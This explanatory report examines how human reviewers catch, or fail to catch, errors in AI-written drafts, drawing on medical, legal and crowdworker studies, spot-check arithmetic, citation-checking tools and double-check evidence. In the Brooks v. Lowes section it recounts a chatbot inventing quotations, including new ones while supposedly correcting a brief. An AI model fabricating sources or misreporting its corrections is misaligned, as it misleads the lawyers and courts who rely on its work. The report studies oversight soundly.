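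Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four faulty drafts. On average, a doctor caught about a third of them, which is the rate used in the refund-letter example and barely enough to justify a £3 review.

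Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that treats any edit as proof of review would have counted those replies as reviewed.

The doctors liked the drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

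The study included only 20 doctors and four errors, so its percentages are imprecise. If five of 20 doctors notice an emergency, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Even at 50%, half of them would tell the parents of a seriously ill child about stomach viruses. The average also depends on which errors the researchers chose, and two of the four were omissions, the hardest kind to catch.

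It is hard to say whether real reviewers would do better. They might take more care, since no patient could come to harm in the simulation, and a doctor who knows the patient may notice more. But Biro and colleagues suggest that errors were rare enough for the doctors' attention to slip, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. A better model would make errors rarer still, so reviewers might pay even less attention.

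Doctors at work can also ignore a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted replies to every message, and 80% of the messages got no reply, so the low usage may not reflect scepticism about the drafts.

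Biro and colleagues had no group of doctors writing their own replies, so the experiment can't show whether the drafts made the doctors perform worse. Some might have missed the child's ketoacidosis anyway. The experiment does suggest that review is better than no review, provided the doctors didn't introduce new mistakes. Without review, all four faulty drafts would have reached patients every time, whereas the doctors stopped them about a third of the time.

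### Easy errors and hard ones

A much larger experiment shows how much the catch rate depends on the error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" ("Scope" refers to a category of emissions), and the workers judged whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves so that they could control the errors.

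This task was about as easy as reviewing gets, because the workers had one claim to check and its source was on the same screen. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

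| Error | Who checked | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Confused digits | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks a rule on the screen | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | 31% |
| Child's diabetic emergency overlooked | Doctors (Medical Economics) | 25% |

The doctors were far better qualified than the online workers, so the table isn't a ranking of the two groups. For the supplier, the results suggest that a clerk with the customer's account open will probably notice £84 written instead of £48, but may well miss that the regulator's rule doesn't apply to that customer.

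People can also approve a false statement quickly. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers up to 15 seconds to find a wrong word in an AI-written description of a picture. Everyone who saw one picture noticed that the sky was not "cloudless". Only one in five noticed that the boat was not made of wood, and the median response took 2.3 seconds. Few offices set a 15-second limit, but a long enough queue can put reviewers under the same time pressure.

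No comparable trial seems to exist for lawyers, financial analysts or customer-service staff approving AI drafts. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders described misleading case summaries as harder to detect than plain citation errors. One had asked an AI assistant whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence and got a reasonable-sounding answer that cited a case. The lawyer read the case and found that the assistant had misstated it, but we can't learn from interviews how many such cases lawyers fail to read.

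### When reviewers make things worse

A reviewer can also change something that was right. One of the suggestions in Beck and colleagues' experiment was correct, but workers had to know two ways to measure emissions from purchased electricity to see this. Only 21% of the workers accepted it.

The break-even rule for review ignored this risk. A fuller version is

p × c × L − (1 − p) × f × M > R

where f is the share of sound texts that the reviewer makes wrong and M is the average loss when this happens. The other terms are as before: p is the chance of a material error, c the catch rate, L the loss from an error and R the cost of a review.

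The new term matters most when the model makes few errors. In the refund example, 200 of 10,000 letters contain an error, and a reviewer who catches a third of them fixes about 67. If the same reviewer introduces an error into just 1% of the 9,800 correct letters, that adds 98 errors. If all errors are equally harmful, review does more harm than good once the reviewer spoils more than about 0.7% of the correct letters.

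*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that come close to comparing reviewed with unreviewed answers. In one, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right, and were right 71% of the time. Always accepting the model's answer would have given them 75%.

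These people had no outside sources to check. In the other experiment, 106 freelancers could use the internet and had about 20 minutes for each of 48 questions. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly. After their research, the freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also given them a list of things to look up. Their checking cost the researchers $17.50 a question and was no more accurate than accepting every answer. The freelancers were also more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

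Both models are now old, and the questions were chosen to be hard for people without expertise, so this isn't a fair test of a lawyer checking a brief in her own field. But a newer model won't necessarily help the reviewer. If it answers more questions correctly, the reviewer has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

Reviewers do seem to add something when they know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, the people who did best tended to have short conversations with the model. This fits a strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model. The supplier's clerk has this kind of advantage if she can see that the customer moved house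 in March and the model can't. She can add much less if she has the same documents as the model and knows less about the rules.

### Reviewed AI text against people working alone

An organisation might accept a weak reviewer if the AI and the reviewer together still produce better text than its staff would write without AI. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it concerns decisions rather than writing.

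*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with the AI were not automatically better than the AI alone.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did no better than people using their usual resources, and worse than the models alone.

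Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy on decisions but improve content creation, and it helped most where people alone did better than the AI. The gain in content creation is encouraging for AI drafting, but approving a finished draft is a decision, and most of the experiments predate today's models.

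For most office text, no experiment has compared the accuracy of reviewed AI drafts with that of text people write themselves. In a simple test, some clerks would write refund letters from scratch while others reviewed AI drafts, and an independent checker would count the errors in both sets. Until someone runs such a test, nobody can assume that either kind of letter is more accurate.

### Remedies for automation bias

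The easiest remedy is a warning, but it does little. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Medical students who saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Respondents disliked such warnings and preferred guidance to check the results.

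Specific warnings look more promising. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people found more errors in three kinds of task when they had a description of where the system tends to fail. For example, a supplier could tell its reviewers that the model often applies English rules to Scottish customers, rather than just telling them to be careful.

Letting reviewers see the tool fail is less reliable. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. The average amount people would then pay to use the tool for a chance at a 50-cent reward fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five, so people adjusted their trust. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers whose first three suggestions were all wrong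 checked the rest no better than workers whose first three were all right.

Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations make people rely more on an answer whether it is right or wrong, probably because an explained answer feels complete. Source citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. Highlighting words a model generated with low confidence has also changed what people do, though the software needs access to the model's confidence. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a related approach, pointing out unsupported claims and omissions in summaries of witness testimony. Help with omissions would be especially valuable if it worked.

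Reviewers could also decide on an answer before they see the AI's. The clerk would look up the refund first and only then open the letter. This is quick for an amount or a date, but for a whole letter it would take nearly as long as writing one. It also offers limited protection to someone who doesn't know the subject. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 committed to a guess first, yet the average probability they gave the model's answer still rose from 53% to 81%. The experiment had no group that skipped the initial guess, so guessing first may have helped a little.

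Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal social media posts and choose the law each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one recommended law with a short explanation, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI favoured the wrong law, 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides chose correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw a single recommendation.

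When the AI was right, the single recommendation led to slightly more correct answers than arguments on both sides (87% against 82%), though the difference could be due to chance. It was also quicker, with a median of 204 seconds against 236. If the difference in accuracy is real, these figures imply that arguments on both sides produce more correct answers overall only when the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. A supplier whose letters are wrong 2% of the time would do better with the single recommendation, unless a missed error does it far more harm than a false correction.

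Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers helped people when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The result for wrong answers carries less weight because it was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to that analysis in advance. Still, the two experiments had similar results. The method would suit a disputed legal interpretation better than a routine refund.

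The design of a "reject" button can affect what reviewers do. Beck and colleagues required half their workers to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These workers rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also made fewer false corrections. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. If missed errors do more harm than false corrections, the supplier should let reviewers flag a letter without fixing it.

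### Does a mandate help?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, is probably the best-known critic of rules requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are largely unable to perform the required oversight. In his view, the policies therefore give false assurance, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, and they shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

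Madeleine Elish makes a related complaint about what she calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the person who takes the blame also shields the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The argument applies easily to chatbot drafts, though neither Green nor Elish was writing about them.

Defenders of mandates can answer that imperfect review still removes errors. They can add that a named signatory gives customers and courts someone to hold responsible, and gives that person a reason to check the text.

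The data support the charge of false assurance quite well. In Biro and colleagues' study, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet three-quarters of the doctors called the drafts safe. A manager who hears that doctors review every reply would presumably be even more confident. This confidence can cancel the benefit of review. If reviewers catch a third of the errors and the company responds by using the model for 50% more letters, as many errors reach customers as before.

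Green's claim that people can't do this kind of review is too strong for simple errors. Online workers with little training caught about four in five confused digits when they could see the source. His claim is much closer to the truth for overlooked emergencies and misapplied rules. The defenders are right that the doctors removed some errors, but the freelancers' results show that review can also achieve nothing at considerable cost.

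There is some evidence that people check harder when they are held responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But paying people to be accurate has done little. Beck and colleagues' bonus for the top tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75. Recchia and colleagues offered their second wave of freelancers $15 for each correct answer, and those without the AI-written list scored 74%, the same as in the first wave. The researchers also changed the instructions, so this is only a rough comparison. A bonus isn't the same as the threat of losing a law licence, but these results suggest that reviewers often fail more from a lack of knowledge, which a rule can't supply, than from a lack of motivation.

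A mandate also adds less than it seems to if people already check AI output. About 75% of the people Kelley and colleagues asked said they do so at least sometimes. But this figure is self-reported, and "sometimes" could mean one answer in 20, so a rule could still increase checking considerably.

Courts offer the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because US lawyers already have a duty to check what they file. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year despite sanctions. The duty doesn't stop every error, but the total doesn't show that it is useless, because lawyers' use of AI has grown too and nobody can count the fake cases they removed before filing.

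None of these experiments measured who gets the blame, so Elish's argument rests on her cases. Her argument is strongest when the person who signs has no real chance of finding the error. It seems fair to hold a clerk responsible for a wrong refund if she had the account open, enough time to check the letter and the authority to stop it. If her employer gave her six minutes for a letter that takes 20 to check, the employer should bear most of the responsibility.

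Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. For the supplier, this would mean testing its reviewers on letters with known errors and counting both the errors they miss and the correct letters they make worse. That seems a reasonable condition for any mandate. The test would take a few days of staff time, and it might show that the clerks check amounts well but need a specialist for the regulator's rules.

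## How to check a draft claim by claim

Reviewers in these experiments did best when they had one claim to check and its source on the same screen. Someone reviewing a whole letter or legal brief can create much the same conditions by splitting it into claims and checking each against its source. This takes longer than reading the text through, but reading mostly catches errors that look wrong, and invented citations rarely look wrong. Expert reviewers missed them in the ICLR submissions and, according to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), missed another 100 in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a similar conference.

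### The steps in order

1. List every claim that could be false. One sentence may contain several: "We overcharged you £48 in March" has an amount, a month and an admission of fault.
2. Open the source for each claim. If a claim has no source, find one or delete the claim.
3. Confirm that the source exists, says what the draft claims, contains any quoted words exactly and is still valid.
4. Recompute every figure from the original data.
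5. Compare every promise with the organisation's actual policy.
6. Put the draft aside, read the source or case file, and ask what the draft leaves out.

Step 3 usually takes the most work. To confirm that a reference exists, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) first used any link or identifier in the reference, then searched the web for the title if that led nowhere. It counted a reference as invented if no such work was found, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors. This rule was lenient to avoid false accusations. A lawyer should be stricter with her own brief, since one wrong number in a citation can send the judge to a different case.

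A source that exists may still not support the claim. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) lists four major errors: the source is about something else, covers the topic without making the point, gives different figures or interpretations, or states the opposite. The minor error is overstatement, where the source supports a weaker claim. For example, a letter overstates a rule if it says a supplier "must" refund late fees when the rule says "may". This is probably the easiest error to miss when skimming, because the source is about late fees and refunds.

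For quotations, the reviewer should search the source for the exact words. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a real court filing. The filing gave the correct reference for a genuine case, Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, but quoted a passage about a lawyer's duty to supervise whose words appear nowhere in the opinion. The Zubulake rulings do discuss the ideas in the passage, so a lawyer who knew the case well might have found the quotation more convincing than someone who didn't.

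The last part of step 3 is easy to forget because an outdated source looks the same as a current one. A higher court may have overturned a ruling, or the regulator may have replaced a rule. Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener, a large free database of US court opinions, has no information on whether a case is still good law, so a lawyer who uses it must check that elsewhere.

### A paragraph with three faults

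Suppose the electricity supplier's model drafts this paragraph, which cites an invented Refund Code:

> We billed you for 1,240 units of electricity, but your meter shows that you used 1,040. At 24p a unit, we owe you £84. Rule 12 of the Refund Code entitles you to "a full refund of any overcharge". We will pay it within five working days.

The reviewer lists six claims and opens the source for each:

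| Claim | Where the reviewer looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,240 units billed | The bill | Correct |
| 1,040 units used | The meter reading | Correct |
| 24p a unit | The customer's tariff for that period | Correct |
| £84 owed | Her own calculation: 200 × £0.24 = £48 | Wrong |
| Rule 12 grants "a full refund of any overcharge" | The current Refund Code | Correct, word for word |
| Payment within five working days | The company's refund policy | No such promise |

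The third fault is an omission, so it is not in the table. The next line of Rule 12 requires customers to claim in writing within a year of the bill, and this bill is eleven months old. The customer would probably wait for her money and lose her right to it. A reviewer who stopped at the quoted words would have approved the citation and missed the most harmful error.

### Why spot checks mislead

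With a long document, a reviewer may be tempted to check a few citations and trust the rest if those turn out to be right. Suppose a text has n claims, k of them false, and the reviewer checks b claims at random. The chance that she sees none of the false ones is

q = C(n − k, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n.

If 14 of 60 citations are false, as in the Flycatcher case, a reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 5% chance of missing every false one (46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58 and so on for ten terms). If only one of 58 is false, as in Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority, her chance of missing it with ten checks is 48/58, or about 83%. To have a 95% chance of finding it, she would need to check 56 of the 58.

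So ten random checks are likely to expose a brief full of false citations, but they are a poor way to establish that a brief has none. If they turn up one false citation, she should check all the others. The figures also hold only if she recognises every false citation she looks at. If she recognises only half of them, she will miss the one false citation among 58 about 91% of the time.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how far to trust a text after a partial check has found nothing wrong. The answer depends on how many texts were sound to begin with. If that share is s, the probability that a text which passed is sound is

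s / (s + (1 − s) × q)

which they call the Predictive Value of Pass. In their main example, half the texts are sound, the other half contain two false claims each, and a reviewer checks five claims. If the texts have ten claims each, a pass raises the probability that a text is sound from 50% to 82%. If they have 80 claims each, it raises the probability only to 53%.

The texts only get longer, but the share that pass rises from 61% to 94%. A manager who watched the pass rate would wrongly conclude that quality had improved.

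Keeping the probability at 80% or above takes five checks for the ten-claim text and 40 for the 80-claim text. Keeping it at 90% or above takes seven checks for the shorter text and 53 for the longer one. The right target depends on the stakes. If releasing a bad text does nine times as much harm as releasing a good one does good, the target is 90%.

The spot check looks even less useful if the reviewer starts from a more optimistic estimate than 50%. If 90% of the 80-claim texts are sound, passing five checks raises the probability that a text is sound only to about 91%, so nearly all of the reviewer's confidence comes from what she believed before checking.

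Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations with thousands of texts assembled from claims that other researchers had labelled true or false, and the results matched the formula. This confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about real reviewers, because the simulated reviewer never made a mistake. The model also treats all claims as equally important and picks them at random. A real reviewer can do better by checking every amount, promise and court precedent and sampling only the rest. She can also ask for a shorter draft, which is often the easiest way to reduce the number of claims.

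### Tools that test whether a source exists

Software can do part of step 3. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free tool that looks up each reference in three scholarly databases and scores how closely the details match. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested it and four similar tools on 104 references from three documents. They also checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, such as a wrong title or a source that nobody could find, and none in the other 71.

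| Tool | Problems missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

RefChecker flagged 68 references. A reviewer who looked up only those would have skipped 36 and missed one problem, a useful reduction in this part of the work. With HalluCiteChecker, she would have skipped 66 and missed 15. The test covered only three documents, and HalRef is designed for papers in one format, so it may do better on those. Badalova and Mayr blame the errors partly on software that misreads PDFs and on databases that lack some genuine sources.

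Legal tools can also mistake a gap in a database for a false citation. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often looked for the case elsewhere. A reviewer who gets a "not found" result should therefore check a fuller database before accusing anyone of inventing a case.

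In the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain that a database lookup can reveal a non-existent case or a mismatched case name. Finding a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misrepresented ruling requires the opinion itself. For their full test, they planted five kinds of error in excerpts from real briefs. A GPT-5 agent with search tools found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error, so in cleaner briefs an even larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms.

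The GPT-5 agent did worst on page numbers, finding 52.8% of the wrong ones, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, all filed before ChatGPT existed. One brief cited volume 216 of a series of law reports instead of volume 276.

### Tools that test whether a source supports a claim

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. Verma gave 13 AI models, one in two settings, a passage of legal text and the source it cited, and asked whether it did. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, so that the models saw the wrong page of the right case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in passages from court opinions and 52% to 83% in passages from lawyers' briefs. GPT-5.4, even with extended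 reasoning, missed 40% of these page errors in the court opinions and 18% in the briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic.

Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. On the court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and flagged 4.1% of the sound citations, while the older GPT-4o caught 60.6% and flagged 34.9%. In a brief with 59 sound citations and one wrong page, Opus 4.6 would raise two or three false alarms and GPT-4o about 21. Telling the models to check the cited page itself made them catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors, since legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

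In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five support checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific research. The checkers marked between about 3% and 18% of the citations as unsupported. On claims that people had labelled, the most lenient checker caught 54% of the unsupported ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones, while the strictest caught 97% and wrongly flagged 75%. A vendor's claim that only 3% of its citations are unsupported therefore means little unless the vendor names the checker and gives its error rates.

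An organisation can at least set the catch rate it wants. Goo and colleagues do this using citations that people have already judged unsupported. Suppose the supplier has 99 of these, and its checker scores each on how well the source seems to support the claim. The supplier ranks the scores from lowest to highest and flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. The checker then has at least a 90% chance of catching a new unsupported citation, as long as new errors resemble the old ones. The method doesn't limit false alarms, which could make it impractical.

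The length of the source also seems to matter. Qian and colleagues' legal checker compared claims with short passages. Judged against two annotators with legal training, it caught 88% of the under-supported claims, and 80% of its flags were right. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, tested ready-made checkers on peer reviews of scientific papers, where the evidence was spread over long technical texts. The checkers did little better than chance at telling whether a review contained unsupported claims. A reviewer can reasonably use a support checker to decide where to look first, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a citation is sound.

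### Why a chatbot's corrections need checking too

A lawyer used Claude to write a brief in Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers, a personal injury case. A law clerk reviewed the draft and found invented quotations. The lawyer had Claude correct the errors, then filed the new version without reviewing it. A federal judge in Louisiana sanctioned the lawyer in May 2026.

Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but granted part of the motion. The lawyer promised that "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation before he files a brief, according to the order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just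 Made Up More Stuff* (2026).

The clerk had done the job well but never saw the version that reached the court. A model writes a replacement quotation the same way it wrote the first, so unless it can look up the ruling, it has no better basis for the second. The corrected brief, like any draft edited after review, should have gone back to the clerk, who could have compared it with the old version and checked every change against the sources.

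Repeated corrections can make a text worse. In one version of Qian and colleagues' system, a second AI process audited each answer and sent it back for rewriting until it met a very strict standard. The audit was not reliable enough for that standard, so the system rewrote nearly every answer. In that version, 48.1% of answers reached the right conclusion with traceable citations, compared with 70.8% when the system accepted any first draft that passed a simple format check.

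Having a model check its own draft can still help before a person reviews it. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), an account of using AI to solve a mathematical problem, reports that asking models to criticise a proposed solution reduced false claims of correctness but did not catch every error. However, *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, found that having the tool verify its own work made it take 2.3 times as long, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

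### Does checking cancel the time saved?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible, because their duties to the court require them to verify its output by hand, and the more they use it, the more they have to check. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers use AI for particular parts of a file, where it may still save time.

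Some evidence from other office work suggests that checking and redoing AI output cancels most of the time saved, but not all of it. *GDPval* (2025) tested AI models on tasks from a range of occupations, and OpenAI announced that models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that this figure leaves out review time. If an expert reviews every output, GPT-5 can make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if every output is perfect. Once the expert also redoes the tasks that GPT-5 gets wrong, the work is only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, a saving of 11% to 28%. Newer models leave less to redo, but someone still has to review their output.

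How much time an AI draft saves after checking depends heavily on the task. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that checking time varies with how novel the claim is, what evidence is available and how much the reviewer knows. With a refund letter, the clerk must open the customer's account whether she writes the letter or checks it, so the model saves her only the typing.

Reviewers can also easily save time by not checking. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes without correcting them. The second analyst looks faster, but someone will have to deal with the wrong figures later. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if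 the average error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix.

In Lijo's mathematical model, trusting a tool too much can lose more time than it saves. Suppose finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with one that gets out takes 600. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value can save about 12 minutes a task by checking less, but the organisation may lose a net 33.5 minutes once it has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo found a similar pattern in an experiment with an AI reviewer. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Overconfidence could plausibly affect people in the same way, though a test of one AI model is weak evidence of that.

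Reviewers can safely check less when a tool cites its sources and states its confidence. In *The Checking Problem*, people needed to review only 49% of such a tool's output. They had to review all the output of a tool that gave no indication of its confidence, because they had no basis for skipping anything.

Testing a tool in advance can also justify checking its output less. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 lets lawyers verify less if earlier tests give them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. Without such tests, a lawyer must check everything or accept the risk.

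The tests take a lot of work. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below the time it takes to find an error divided by the time that finding it saves, or 5 / (600 − 10), about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that drafts are that good, the supplier would have to check 352 of them thoroughly and find no errors. At 20 minutes a letter and £30 an hour, this would cost about £3,500, which is reasonable if it sends 10,000 refund letters. It would have to repeat the tests when the model changes, which can happen without a new version name. A lawyer who files a dozen briefs a year could not realistically collect 352, so she has to keep checking every citation.

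## What a second reviewer adds, and when four-eyes review fails

Even a reviewer who checks every claim will miss some errors, so some organisations have a second person check the text too. Suppose each of the electricity supplier's reviewers catches a third of the errors in refund letters, about as many as the doctors caught in Biro and colleagues' experiment. The first reviewer misses two-thirds. If the second works independently, she catches a third of those, which leaves 2/3 × 2/3, or four-ninths. Together they catch five-ninths, about 56%. For any catch rate c, two independent reviewers catch

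1 − (1 − c)²

of the errors. If the second reviewer only confirms the first one's decision, the supplier pays for two reviews and still catches a third.

Even an independent second reviewer can be a bad deal. Of the 200 faulty letters in a batch of 10,000, the first reviewer stops about 67 and the second another 44. At £500 an error, the second prevents about £22,200 of losses, but her reviews cost £30,000. She is as good as the first reviewer but has fewer errors left to find, so the break-even rule for her is

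p × (1 − c) × c × L > R

If 2% of letters contain an error, each review costs £3 per letter, and each reviewer catches a third of the errors that reach them, the first review is worth its cost when the average error costs more than £450, and the second when it costs more than £675. If each reviewer caught 80% of errors, the thresholds would be about £190 and £940. A second review is harder to justify when the first reviewer is good, because fewer errors are left to catch.

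### Less effort and shared blind spots

People may also try less hard in a pair than alone, because each can count on the other to find what they miss. Psychologists call this social loafing. If it lowers each reviewer's catch rate to d, two independent reviewers still beat one who works at full effort as long as

d > 1 − √(1 − c)

When c is one third, this threshold is about 18%, so both reviewers could lose almost half their catch rate before the pair did worse than one person. When c is 80%, the threshold is 55%. Both cases allow for a lot of loafing, but a supplier whose reviewers were near the threshold would be paying for a second review that added almost nothing.

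Shared blind spots can't make a pair worse than one reviewer, but they can wipe out the benefit even if both people work hard and never speak to each other. In each row of this table, a single reviewer catches a third of the errors on average:

| How hard the errors are to catch | Caught by two reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer has a one-in-three chance with every error | 56% |
| Each has a two-in-three chance with half the errors and no chance with the rest | 44% |
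| Both always catch the same third and never catch the rest | 33% |

In general, two reviewers together catch a fraction 1 − (1 − c)² − v of errors, where c is a single reviewer's average catch rate and v is the variance of that rate from one error to another.

Two clerks trained on the same manual will probably both lack whatever knowledge it leaves out. They also read the same fluent draft, and a false sentence that sounds right to one is likely to sound right to the other. Fifteen of Biro's 20 doctors missed the child's diabetic emergency, so two picked at random would both have missed it 55% of the time.

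### Double checks on hospital wards

The best data on second checks come from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a drug before a patient receives it. Second checks of AI text probably go wrong in the same ways, but the error rates won't carry over, because comparing a syringe with a prescription is more mechanical than checking a letter.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double check for most drugs, meaning that the two nurses were not to share details that might influence each other. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double check, 92.5% got a primed one, in which one nurse told the other something about what they were checking. Only 1% got an independent check, and the other 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. A manager who looked only at whether a second nurse had taken part would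 have thought that almost everyone followed the rule.

The primed checks made little or no difference to the error rate, which was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The rates are high partly because the researchers counted departures from procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. After they adjusted for factors such as the nurses' experience, the difference was still not statistically significant, though the data could not rule out a moderate benefit. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which cost the hospital about A$2.7 million a year. Only 36 of the required checks were independent, too few for the researchers to tell whether independence would have helped.

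Error rates were lower when nurses chose to double-check drugs that didn't require a second nurse, at 29 per 100 doses compared with 37 without a double check. This may be because nurses ask for help when they are unsure, which is when help is most useful. But the checks weren't assigned at random, so the two groups of doses may have differed in other ways.

Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 earlier studies and concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking beats single-checking. They rated three of the studies as high quality, and only one of those found fewer errors with double checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, objected in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies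 are scarce but still recommended judicious use of independent checks. That defence is fair, but it is little help to a hospital whose nurses almost never check independently.

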